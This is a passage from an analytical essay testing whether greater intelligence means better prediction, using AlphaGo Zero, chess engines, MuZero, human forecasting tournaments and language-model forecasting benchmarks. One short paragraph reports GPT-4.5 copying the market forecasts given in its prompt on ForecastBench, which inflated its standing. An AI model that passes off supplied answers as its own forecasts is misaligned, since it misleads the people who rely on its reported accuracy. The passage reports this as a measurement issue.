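Because AlphaGo Zero had the rules, it could perfectly predict the immediate effect of any move from the start, when it was still playing at random. These predictions, which are the transition probabilities that Richens and colleagues' method would recover, never improved. Its judgement of consequences many moves away did improve, but this took time even where the consequences were simple. In a "ladder", for example, one player chases the other's stones diagonally, sometimes across the whole board. Human beginners learn about ladders almost immediately, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in its training.

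### Predicting professional games

For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network with the same design on games between human amateurs. They tested how well each network predicted the moves and the winners in a separate set of professional games. The outcome errors below are on the same scale as the Brier score, so predicting a 50% chance of winning every time would give an error of 0.25.

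| Network | Professional moves predicted | Outcome error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, 40 days, larger network | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The human-trained network was the best at predicting professional moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of starting to learn. So a system can become a much better player than another without predicting expert moves as well. The self-taught program did predict game outcomes better, according to the paper's table of errors, although a sentence in the main text states the reverse.

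This comparison isn't quite a fair test of how much a network can learn from human games. When the researchers trained the network on those games, they gave the outcome only a hundredth of its usual weight to stop the network from memorising results. With more weight on the outcome, the network might have predicted winners better or might only have memorised them.

The last row is harder for a defender of the step version to explain. The program with the larger network was the strongest in the researchers' tournament and won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0. But its network was no better than the three-day network at predicting who would win a professional game, probably because it had learned to predict games between copies of itself. From a position where AlphaGo Zero would nearly always win, two humans may both miss the winning line and play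 a close game. A fairer test of its predictions would use its own games, or games between other very strong programs.

In a second experiment, Silver and colleagues compared two network designs. AlphaGo Lee had used one network to predict moves and another to predict the winner, while AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both. The researchers trained both designs on the same two million self-play games and combined each with the same search. Merging the networks made the predictions of professional moves slightly less accurate but reduced the error in predicting the winner. It also added about 600 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, a lead that means winning about 97% of games.

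Some of this gain came from speed rather than accuracy, because a single network takes less computation and the search could examine more positions in the same time. Silver and colleagues thought it more important that learning both tasks together gave the network a more broadly useful representation of the board. The step version holds for this change if the domain's predictions are about who will win, but not if they are about which moves professionals will play. In the same experiment, replacing AlphaGo Lee's older type of network with a newer one improved both kinds of prediction and added over 600 Elo points.

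### The same network with and without search

In their final tournament, Silver and colleagues also tested AlphaGo Zero's network, trained for 40 days, without search. It played whichever move it gave the highest probability and earned a rating of 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015. With search and five seconds per move, the same network reached 5,185. On the usual Elo formula, a player 2,130 points behind would win about one game in 200,000.

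The network's parameters, and therefore its learned predictions, were identical in both cases. On one reading, ability improved enormously without any improvement in prediction, as with the van program that compares more routes using the same traffic estimates. That would be a serious counterexample to the step version.

On the other reading, the search computes better predictions. Suppose the network estimates a 60% chance of winning after move A and 55% after move B. The search then finds a reply to A that leaves only a 20% chance of winning. Its revised estimate for A is still a prediction of the same event, and probably a more accurate one. Silver and colleagues describe the values in this kind of search as predictions of the winner of simulated games. Benthall would presumably agree, since he lists accuracy of computation among the ways to predict better, and search gets more out of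 what the network has already learned.

Scoring predictions made with and without search on the same positions would test which reading is right. For each of several thousand positions, the tester would record the chance of winning after every plausible move, as estimated by the network alone and by the search. A much stronger program would then play on from each move many times to establish how often it led to a win. The second reading would be right if the search's estimates had a much better Brier score, and if this score and the Elo rating improved together as the number of simulations increased. The first would be right if strength rose while accuracy stayed flat. Silver and colleagues give outcome errors only for the networks without search, so their figures aren't enough to decide between the two readings.

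A further test is needed because the network on its own chose moves using only its move probabilities, not its estimates of who would win. A third player could look only one move ahead and pick the move with the best estimated chance of winning. Any gain over the network alone would come from using an existing prediction rather than improving one.

The second reading probably explains most of the gap. Go has no chance events, so a player that reliably finds winning moves must at least distinguish them from losing ones, and looking at the opponent's replies is an obvious way to do that. As with the two doors, the player only needs to rank its options correctly, so its probabilities could still be poor. This reading doesn't make every gain from search a gain in prediction by definition, because the claim that A wins 20% of the time can turn out to be wrong.

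If search does improve prediction, that seems to support Benthall's step version but weaken the case for his pessimism about algorithms. Five seconds of search per move would then have improved AlphaGo Zero's predictions enough to add 2,130 Elo points, with no new data and no change to what it had learned. Repeated training on the search's results also took the network from random play to roughly professional level without search, so the gains from computation lasted beyond a single move.

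### Predicting human chess moves

Chess provides a better test of whether strong players predict people well, because millions of people have played recorded games online. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) took games from Lichess and divided the players into nine groups by rating, from 1100 to 1900. A program had to predict the move the human played in each position. Each group's test contained about 500,000 positions and excluded opening moves and moves made in a rush at the end.

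They tested three kinds of program. Stockfish is a traditional engine that relies on fast search, and limiting how many moves ahead it searches makes it weaker. Leela is an open-source relative of AlphaGo Zero, and its earlier versions are weaker because they had less training. The researchers built the third, Maia, by training Leela's kind of network on human games. The table gives each version's accuracy on the group it predicted best.

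| Program | Version | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Depth 1 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish | Depth 5 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish | Depth 15 | 41.1% |
| Leela | Weakest tested | 26.3% |
| Leela | Strongest tested | 46.0% |
| Maia | Trained on players rated 1100 | 50.8% |
| Maia | Trained on players rated 1900 | 52.9% |

Chess positions typically allow around thirty moves, so a random guess would be right about 3% of the time. All the programs do far better than that, and to some extent accuracy rises with strength. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg conclude that anyone who wants to predict even a fairly weak player with Stockfish should use the strongest version available, although it plays far better than that player. Weak players often play good moves, particularly when only one move is any good. After a capture, for example, almost everyone sees that they should take back.

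The relationship between an engine's strength and its ability to predict human moves is weak, however. Stockfish predicts people better when it looks one move ahead than when it looks five moves ahead, and versions limited to depths of 11, 13 and 15 predict almost equally well despite large differences in strength. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) reports a later test in which the strongest of three versions of Leela predicted 44.0% of moves on average, slightly fewer than the weakest (44.5%). In the same test, an original Maia model predicted 51.4% and its successor, Maia-2, predicted 53.3%.

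When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg gave Maia even a small amount of the search that is essential to Leela's strength, its accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. Search does not always have this effect, since Tang and colleagues mention a later study in which another kind of search improved the prediction of human moves. But ordinary search is meant to find the winning move, which a human may not have seen. Even if it helps an engine predict who would win with good play, it can make the engine worse at predicting what people will do.

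The two kinds of prediction also have different limits. Self-play supplies unlimited data about what wins, but none about how people play. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a network trained on 91 million human games. Allie predicted 55.7% of human moves, compared with 51.6% for the best-matched Maia models and 53.7% for GPT-3.5, a language model not designed for chess. Doubling Allie's size barely helped, because the main constraint was the supply of human games. This is the kind of dependence on outside data that Benthall had in mind. With search, however, Allie was competitive with opponents of grandmaster strength, although it had learned only from human games.

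The newest program in this line, Maia-3 from *Chessformer* (2026), learned from Lichess games played up to July 2025. *Matilda* (2026) calls it the most accurate current predictor of human moves. Predicting a particular player's moves remains harder. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), further training on individual players' games improved Maia-2's average accuracy by only 0.5%.

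Stockfish can excel at chess while failing to predict most human moves because it looks for a move that works against the best possible reply. In a two-player game with no hidden information, such a move also works against any other reply. Suppose one move keeps a sure win, while another sets a trap that catches four weak players in five but loses to anyone who spots it. An engine can play the first move against any opponent. If every safe move leads only to a draw, a program that could predict its opponent might do better by setting the trap. In traffic or business, there is usually no action that works whatever other people do, so predicting them matters more.

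The level version of the prediction claim is therefore false for chess if "predicting in that domain" means predicting an opponent's next move. The claim remains plausible if the phrase means predicting the results of one's own moves against good play.

### MuZero and value equivalence

AlphaGo Zero used the rules of Go to look ahead. A later program, MuZero, learns the model it uses to look ahead. It achieved state-of-the-art results in chess, Go and Atari video games, according to *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021). MuZero's training doesn't require it to predict the next board or the next picture on the screen.

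MuZero turns its observations into internal numbers and learns how those numbers should change after each action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that training checks only three predictions at each step: the reward, the value (the total reward still to come), and the policy, which should match the result of a search. Training sets no target for the internal numbers themselves. If the background of a video game changes colour without affecting the score, training does not require MuZero to predict the change.

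*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) offers a theory of why this can work. The value of following a policy $\pi$ for one step from a state $s$ is

$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,r + \gamma\,v(s')\,\right],$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state, $v(s')$ is what that state is worth, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Two models are value equivalent if they give the same answer to this calculation for every policy and every function $v$ in some chosen set. They can disagree about everything else. The paper conjectures that this captures the essential idea behind MuZero's way of learning a model, while ignoring many details.

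A value-equivalent model can be wrong about every individual outcome. A van's trip over the bridge takes either 20 or 60 minutes, and 32 on average. A model that always predicts 32 minutes is wrong about every trip. But if the company cares only about average delivery time, the model gives the correct value and ranks the bridge above the 35-minute ring road.

MuZero learns to predict only what its choices depend on, so it is poor evidence that intelligence requires predicting everything in a domain. Its training still depends on prediction as heavily as AlphaGo Zero's does.

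How well MuZero learns even those predictions is less certain. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) explains that a model guarantees optimal planning if it gives the correct long-run value for every deterministic policy, including policies the agent has never tried. *Proper Value Equivalence* proves, under a modest smoothness assumption, that reducing a variant of MuZero's training error also reduces the error in these long-run values, but the proof covers only the policy that MuZero is following. MuZero could therefore predict the value of its own policy accurately and, like AIXI, still be wrong about actions it never takes.

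A value-equivalent model also depends on what the agent is trying to achieve. If the van company starts to care about arriving within 40 minutes, the 32-minute model implies that the bridge is always fast enough, but three in ten vans that cross it will be late. Vans on the ring road, which takes 35 minutes, will never be late. The agents in Richens and colleagues' theorem must handle many goals, so averages are not enough for them, whereas MuZero learns each game with one fixed way of scoring.

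## Human forecasters and how far intelligence explains their skill

None of these game-playing programs forecasts anything outside its own game. People forecast elections, wars and prices, and psychologists can give the same people ordinary intelligence tests to see whether more intelligent people forecast better.

Much of the evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016) reports that the tournament recruited more than 25,000 forecasters, who made well over a million predictions. Five university teams competed. The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock launched one of them, the Good Judgment Project, to find out whether some people are naturally better at prediction and whether training could make people better at it. The project tested its volunteers'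 abilities and ran experiments on them while they forecast.

### How the tournament worked

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analysed the first two years. IARPA set 199 questions, such as whether the rating agency Moody's would downgrade Greek government debt between October 3 and November 30, 2011. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average, and forecasters could revise their probabilities until a question closed. The analysis covers 743 people who took part in both years and made at least 30 predictions.

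The project used Brier's original scale, which gives scores twice as large as the modern one. Someone who gave every possible answer the same probability would have scored 0.53, and the average forecaster scored 0.30. Volunteers chose their own questions and could have looked skilful by picking easy ones, so the researchers compared each person's score with other people's scores on the same question.

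The differences between forecasters were not mainly due to luck. After the first 25 questions closed, the researchers identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters. The top 100 stayed ahead by more than half a standard deviation over the remaining questions.

### What went with accuracy

Before forecasting, the volunteers took about two hours of tests. One was a short form of Raven's matrices, which uses abstract pattern puzzles to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Others tested political knowledge with true-or-false statements, and a questionnaire measured "actively open-minded thinking", the willingness to weigh evidence against one's own views. The table shows each measure's correlation with accuracy. The last column gives the square of the correlation, which is the share of the variance in accuracy that the measure accounts for.

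| Measure | Correlation with accuracy | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices | 0.23 | 5% |
| Intelligence tests combined | 0.22 | 5% |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 | 5% |
| Open-minded thinking | 0.10 | 1% |
| Time spent before forecasting | 0.30 | 9% |
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.49 | 24% |

(A sentence in the paper gives 0.59 for knowledge and accuracy, but the paper's own table of correlations shows that this figure relates the two knowledge tests to each other.)

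A correlation of 0.23 is weak. If both measures follow a bell curve, then in a random pair of volunteers, the one with the higher Raven's score is the better forecaster about 57% of the time. The one who makes more forecasts per question is the better forecaster about 66% of the time.

Intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness together account for about 10% of the variance in forecasting skill. Effort, training and teamwork account for 34%. All six together account for 41%, which is less than the sum of the two shares because they overlap.

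The figure for effort partly reflects timing. Someone who updates a forecast after a month has an extra month of news to draw on. When the researchers looked only at each person's first forecast, the advantage of frequent updating disappeared, while the link with intelligence remained. More intelligent volunteers also updated somewhat more often, so intelligence helped them partly through effort.

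The correlation between Raven's scores and accuracy fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50, so practice seems to have weakened the link. If intelligence is the efficiency with which someone acquires skills, as Chollet defines it, we should expect roughly this pattern, because fast learners pull ahead early and the others gradually catch up. The later questions may also have depended less on reasoning ability.

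### Volunteers who were already able

These correlations probably understate the link in the general population. The project required a bachelor's degree, and almost two thirds of the volunteers had some postgraduate training. They averaged 8.56 out of 12 on Raven's matrices, against 7.07 for first-year students at the University of Toronto. On a three-question test of whether people override a tempting wrong answer, they averaged 2.10, close to the MIT students' average of 2.18.

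Statisticians call the resulting problem range restriction. When everyone in a sample is able, ability varies less, so it can account for less of the variation in anything else. The standard correction is

$$r_c = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 + (u^2 - 1)\,r^2}},$$

where $r$ is the correlation in the sample and $u$ is how many times more widely ability varies in the population than in the sample. If $u$ is 1.5, the correlation of 0.23 becomes 0.33. If $u$ is 2, it becomes 0.43, and intelligence accounts for 18% of the variance instead of 5%. The formula assumes that the relation is the same among people the project never tested. Nor do the averages tell us what $u$ was, because a group can score high and still vary a good deal.

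Imprecise tests also weaken correlations. Mellers, Stone and colleagues put the reliability of their Raven's test at 0.71 and that of their accuracy scores at 0.88, where 1 would mean no measurement error. Dividing the correlation of 0.23 by the square root of their product gives 0.29. With $u$ at 2, the range correction then raises it to about 0.52. The true correlation could therefore be much stronger than the published one, but a large part of the increase depends on a guess about $u$.

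Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, found that intelligence again consistently predicted accuracy in data from two seasons of a different tournament, so the link is not limited to one group of volunteers.

### Tests of forecasting skill

Newer research has found far higher correlations. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) combined 20 scores from a battery of cognitive tests into one measure of ability. This measure correlated with forecasting accuracy at 0.71 in a pilot with 170 people and at about 0.67 in a second study with 1,194 people, where it accounted for 45% of the variance.

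Range restriction may explain some of the gap, because Merkle and colleagues recruited the pilot's participants on Facebook, while the Good Judgment Project had recruited through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. But the task also differed. The pilot's participants predicted the future values of time series in a survey instead of following the news for months, which left much less room for differences in effort. In the tournament, those differences accounted for more of the variance than anything else.

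The tests were also closer to forecasting. In several, people had to extrapolate a series or revise a probability. One tested for denominator neglect, the tendency to think that 9 chances in 100 are better than 1 in 10 because nine is the larger number. That test takes two or three minutes, and scores on it alone correlated with accuracy at more than 0.5. *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) introduced a related questionnaire that measures whether people's probabilities are consistent with each other.

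Such tests help identify good forecasters, but they make the link with intelligence harder to interpret, because reasoning about probabilities is itself part of forecasting. Raven's matrices, which involve no probabilities, were among the most informative tests in Merkle and colleagues' battery, so general reasoning ability does seem to be involved.

The Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies forecasting methods, has built a one-hour test from this work. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it explains 75% of the variance in people's accuracy. The test includes real forecasting questions as well as cognitive tasks, so intelligence alone does not account for that 75%. A newsletter article with the same title, written for *Telling the Future* by a former Good Judgment Project participant, gives lower figures of more than 60% for the whole test and about 40%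 for the cognitive tasks alone.

The institute also found that sensitivity to base rates (how often similar events have happened) and skill at Bayesian reasoning both predict accuracy even among people with equal scores on traditional intelligence measures. So forecasting draws on something more specific than general ability. A third of the superforecasters, whom the Good Judgment Project had singled out for their accuracy, did not score above the 75th percentile on the test. According to the newsletter, the test is better at finding the worst forecasters than the best, which suggests that most of what separates excellent forecasters from competent ones is still unmeasured.

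### Training, teams and superforecasters

To learn what would make a given person forecast better, we need experiments rather than correlations. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or none, and to work alone or in a team. The most effective training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from base rates, average several estimates, and watch for errors such as overconfidence. Team members shared news and criticised each other's reasoning online.

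The next table gives average Brier scores in the second year, on the original scale, for questions that stayed open at least a month.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

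In the middle two weeks, training cut the error of people working alone by 8%, and teamwork without training cut it by 18%. Trained teams did 28% better than untrained individuals. Training made little difference to teams in the first and last weeks of that year, although it had helped throughout the first year.

In the data that Mellers, Stone and colleagues analysed, volunteers' Raven's scores were almost uncorrelated with training (0.02) and with team membership (−0.04). Groups with practically equal measured intelligence therefore produced forecasts of clearly different quality, with trained volunteers and team members doing better.

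This shows that prediction can also improve without a gain in intelligence, which is consistent with the prediction claim. A defender of the claim could add that someone who learns to use base rates has become more intelligent about world politics, even if her Raven's score is the same. That is a reasonable use of "intelligent", but it would make the claim true by definition.

The training weakens Benthall's pessimism about the prior. Even without hundreds of matching cases, a forecaster can choose a better starting estimate by looking for a suitable group of past events. One question asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without a death. In December a Chinese fisherman killed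 a South Korean coast guard officer, and trained teams scored worse on this question than untrained individuals (1.44 against 1.31). The training helped across all the questions, though it didn't guarantee a good score on any single one. But because people were taught the method, the experiment shows only that a short lesson can improve forecasts, and learning a method is easier than inventing it.

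The superforecasters in the table were the top 2% of the first year's forecasters. The researchers put 60 of them into five teams of twelve. They did not slip back towards the average in the second year, as we would expect if luck had produced their early success. Because the researchers did not assign them at random, we can't say how much of their lead came from talent and how much from working together. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) attributes their performance to cognitive ability, task-specific skill, motivation and surroundings, and calls superforecasters "partly discovered and partly created".

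### Experts who forecast badly

People may be able to master a subject without forecasting it well. The best-known evidence for this is Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Starting in 1988, Tetlock asked experts to estimate the probabilities of events up to five years ahead, such as a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev or a peaceful end to apartheid. According to a summary by Mellers, Stone and colleagues, the experts often struggled to beat simple statistical models, or even chance.

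Experts can still have useful knowledge about the future. Studies like this use questions on which informed people disagree, so they leave out what specialists consider obvious, which is much of what they know. Statistical models also set a high standard, since base rates are hard to beat, as the tournament's training assumed. And the average hides differences between experts. Those Tetlock called foxes, who drew on many small ideas, were less overconfident than the hedgehogs, who relied on one big idea. In the Good Judgment Project, volunteers' ratings of themselves as foxes or hedgehogs correlated with accuracy at only 0.09, though a single self-rating may be too crude to capture the distinction. Volunteers who knew more about politics did tend to forecast better.

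Later comparisons also suggest that professional expertise is not enough. In 2016, Goldstein, Hartman and colleagues found that superforecasters outperformed US intelligence analysts on the same questions by roughly 30%. But researchers had chosen the superforecasters for their accuracy, while intelligence agencies hire analysts for many reasons, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the analysts' expertise helped or hurt.

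One explanation is the analysts' working conditions. Mellers, Stone and colleagues point out that analysts often make vague forecasts without numbers, so nobody can score them and the analysts don't learn how accurate they were. Agencies also have reason to warn too often after missing an attack and too rarely after raising a false alarm. Expertise is more reliably accompanied by good probabilities in fields with quick and clear feedback. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues cite earlier studies that found good calibration among meteorologists forecasting rain and expert bridge players judging whether they would make a contract.

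These experts are a counterexample to the level version of the prediction claim only if "predicting in that domain" means forecasting political events years ahead. Tetlock did not test how well they could do anything else. A diplomat may be excellent at her job because she can predict how the other side will react to an offer tomorrow, but the studies did not score predictions about the effects of one's own actions.

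### One person becoming more intelligent

More intelligent people forecast better on average. Their advantage was small in the tournament and considerably larger in Merkle and colleagues' studies. Even if the correlation were 0.7, the less intelligent of two randomly chosen people would be the better forecaster about a quarter of the time.

All these correlations compare different people, whereas the prediction claim is about one system that changes. A pattern across people can reverse within one person. Faster typists, for example, tend to make fewer errors than slower ones, but a typist who speeds up usually makes more. Intelligent people may forecast well partly because they have read more over many years, in which case a sudden rise in someone's reasoning ability would not immediately bring the same advantage. To test the step version on people, researchers would have to raise some people's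 intelligence and compare their forecasts with those of an untreated group. The Good Judgment Project's experiments changed how people worked and whom they worked with, but not their intelligence.

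## Language models and whether forecasting rises with general ability

AI companies make new language models several times a year, and each is usually better than the last at mathematics, programming and answering questions. Researchers can check whether it also forecasts better. A similar experiment on people isn't possible because no one knows how to make a person much more intelligent.

Language models also suit this test because they learn by predicting text. In basic training, a model reads text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that followed. Most of the model's other abilities develop from this training in prediction, yet people judge it by other things, such as whether its code runs.

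### Compression and benchmark scores

Better prediction makes a text cheaper to store. If the sender and the receiver of a message run the same model, the sender has to transmit only what the model could not foresee. An item to which the model gave a probability of $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. Take a record of 100 days on the bridge, 70 clear and 30 jammed. A model that says 50% every day needs 100 bits to store the record, and one that always puts the chance of a jam at 30% needs 88. A much better model, which gives 90% each day to whatever then happens, needs only 15. For ordinary text, the usual measure is

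$$\text{bits per character} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log_2 p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$th of $N$ tokens and $T$ is the number of characters. Basic training reduces this same quantity, so learning to predict text and learning to compress it are one task.

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how well 31 public models compressed recent web pages, computer code and mathematics papers, and compared the results with the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. In each area, models that needed fewer bits to encode the text scored higher, and the relationship was nearly linear, with a correlation of about −0.95.

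In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave several newer coding models the same tests and found no clear relation between compression and scores. They suspected that the scores were unreliable, because some developers had mixed practice at following instructions into basic training and some models returned answers in a form that the scoring program could not use. The researchers therefore briefly trained every model on 4,995 well-formatted examples, drawn from material the models should already have seen. On one benchmark, this cut the number of empty answers from StarCoder2-3B from 136 to 1. On a wider range of tasks and programming languages, bits per character then correlated at −0.956 with the logarithm of the score. In a relation of this kind, each equal saving in bits multiplies the score by the same factor instead of adding the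 same number of points.

Skill at predicting text is therefore a good guide to what these models can do, which fits the level version of the prediction claim. The evidence supports the step version less well, because a model that stops returning empty answers does more useful work without necessarily predicting code any better. Huang and colleagues also limited their main study to base models, which have had only basic training, and left out post-trained models because these no longer predict arbitrary text. Post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, makes a model more useful to most people but worse at predicting text. A defender of the step version could reply that post-training only brings out intelligence the model already had, which Huang and colleagues describe as a common belief.

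### ForecastBench

Predicting the next word of a web page is a different task from predicting next month's oil price. The Forecasting Research Institute tests the second kind with ForecastBench, which Karger, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024. Every two weeks the researchers draw new yes-or-no questions from nine sources. About half are market questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The rest are dataset questions that a program generates from statistics, such as whether protests in Niger will increase by at least 10%.

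When models forecast events that haven't happened yet, they can't have read the answers in training. Testing them on past questions is faster but much less reliable, because a developer may be wrong about when a model's training data ends, and a search tool may return an article from after the event. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform that runs its own AI tournaments, reviewed several claims that models had matched superforecasters on past questions and did not find them conclusive. One of those results did not hold up on a different set of questions.

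In the first round, in 2024, 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public answered 200 of the questions. The superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096, and the public's scored 0.121. The best of 17 language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122 with access to the crowd's forecasts on the market questions. The best score by a model without those forecasts was 0.136.

Later models and the superforecasters answered different questions, so the institute now adjusts each score for question difficulty. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported in October 2025 that on this scale GPT-4 scored 0.131, GPT-4.5 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081. The public's median forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd in a year.

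GPT-4.5 stayed ahead of newer models on market questions partly by copying the market forecasts in its prompt. It submitted exactly the given forecast on 26 of 122 market questions, and overall its answers correlated with those forecasts at 0.994. Models that received no market forecasts could not copy them, and the best of these models still improved by about 0.036 Brier points a year on market questions.

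The copying raises the question of whether models' forecasts add any information to the market price. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, analysed 25 rounds of ForecastBench and concluded that they add almost none, and that larger models add no more than smaller ones. The group is little known and nobody has reviewed its preprint. Some traders' results suggest that models do add information. One developer of Preseen, an AI forecasting system, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Luck may have contributed, and so may speed, since a program can check hundreds of markets a week for mispriced bets.

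The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* lists several systems whose accuracy was, by July 2026, statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The best came from the company Cassi AI. If its system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters.

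However, the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on the 2026 questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing steadily improving systems with this fixed record, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer. People may also have improved since 2024, partly with the help of AI. Metaculus cites an experiment with 991 participants in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made people's forecasts 24–28% more accurate.

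Another objection, from a superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, is that with enough entries, one will eventually pass the human mark by luck. If 20 slightly weaker systems each had an independent 10% chance of doing so, at least one would succeed 88% of the time. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the provisional leaderboard. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) points out that only one did by April, after more questions had resolved. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

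### Bots against professional forecasters

Metaculus compares people and machines on the same questions at the same time, so it doesn't have to rely on older human forecasts. In each tournament, a team of its best human forecasters, the Pros, answers some of the questions that AI bots answer. Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. It combines the forecasts within each team, then scores the bots against the Pros by comparing the logarithms of the probabilities the two teams gave to what happened. If the Pros give 80% to an event that then happens, the bots score about −1 for saying 79% and −20 for saying 65.5%.

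| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

Language models improved a great deal during the first four tournaments. The best-placed of Metaculus's own bots ran on GPT-4o in the first and on o3, a much stronger reasoner, in the fourth. Yet the bots did not narrow the gap with the Pros. Metaculus notes that the uncertainty intervals are so wide that the true gap might have been about 15 points throughout, but there is no sign that forecasting improved in step with general ability.

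The gap between the Pros and the bots nearly closed in spring 2026. The Pros still had the better forecast on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin. Individually, the Pros kept a clearer lead, and nine of the ten finished above every bot in total score.

Language models are further behind the Pros when they work without the elaborate programs that competitors build around them. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 20 and the Pros scored 36 on a leaderboard in Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*, where GPT-4o is set at zero. When Metaculus (2026) launched the current version of this benchmark in February, it projected that such models would pass the Pros by mid-2027.

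### The Metaculus Cup of September 2026

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and bots. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of one ship. Entrants earned points for accuracy and for being accurate early. The winning bot belonged to Jeffrey Liang, a hobbyist in Texas who says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat the bots of four startups that had together raised more than $15 million.

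The result comes from one season's ranking. A Cup has only about fifty questions, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, which also found that most of the people and bots in the spring top ten were no longer in it partway through the summer. Luck could easily decide the order among entrants of similar skill. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places while the summer Cup was under way. If those ten entrants had been equally good, AIs would have taken both first and second place 22% of the time.

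Liang's bot was also leading a separate contest between AIs when Hindustan Times reported its Cup win, so it probably didn't win by luck alone. But the people who enter the Cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and its questions cover events no more than four months ahead. The result is good evidence that the best AI systems forecast about as well as strong human competitors over a few months, but much weaker evidence that they forecast better.

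### How closely forecasting follows general ability

Among the 2024 models that Karger and colleagues tested, Brier scores correlated at −0.68 with ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, and at −0.67 with the amount of computation used in training. Both correlations are negative because a lower Brier score means better forecasting. The Arena ratings account for a little under half of the variance in forecasting accuracy.

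The link between forecasting and general ability is no closer than the usual link between two tests of language models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. Epoch AI correlated ranks, so its figure is only roughly comparable with the one for forecasting. Still, the two figures suggest that forecasting rises with general ability much as mathematics does, and they give no reason to think forecasting is special.

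Individual models can also depart from the trend. In spring 2026 Metaculus ranked 65 bots that used the same prompt but, in most cases, different language models. GPT-5.1 scored 11.3, while its successor, GPT-5.2, scored 8.6, barely above the older o3 at 8.5. The margins of error overlap, so GPT-5.2 may not be a worse forecaster than GPT-5.1, but the test gives no sign that it is better.

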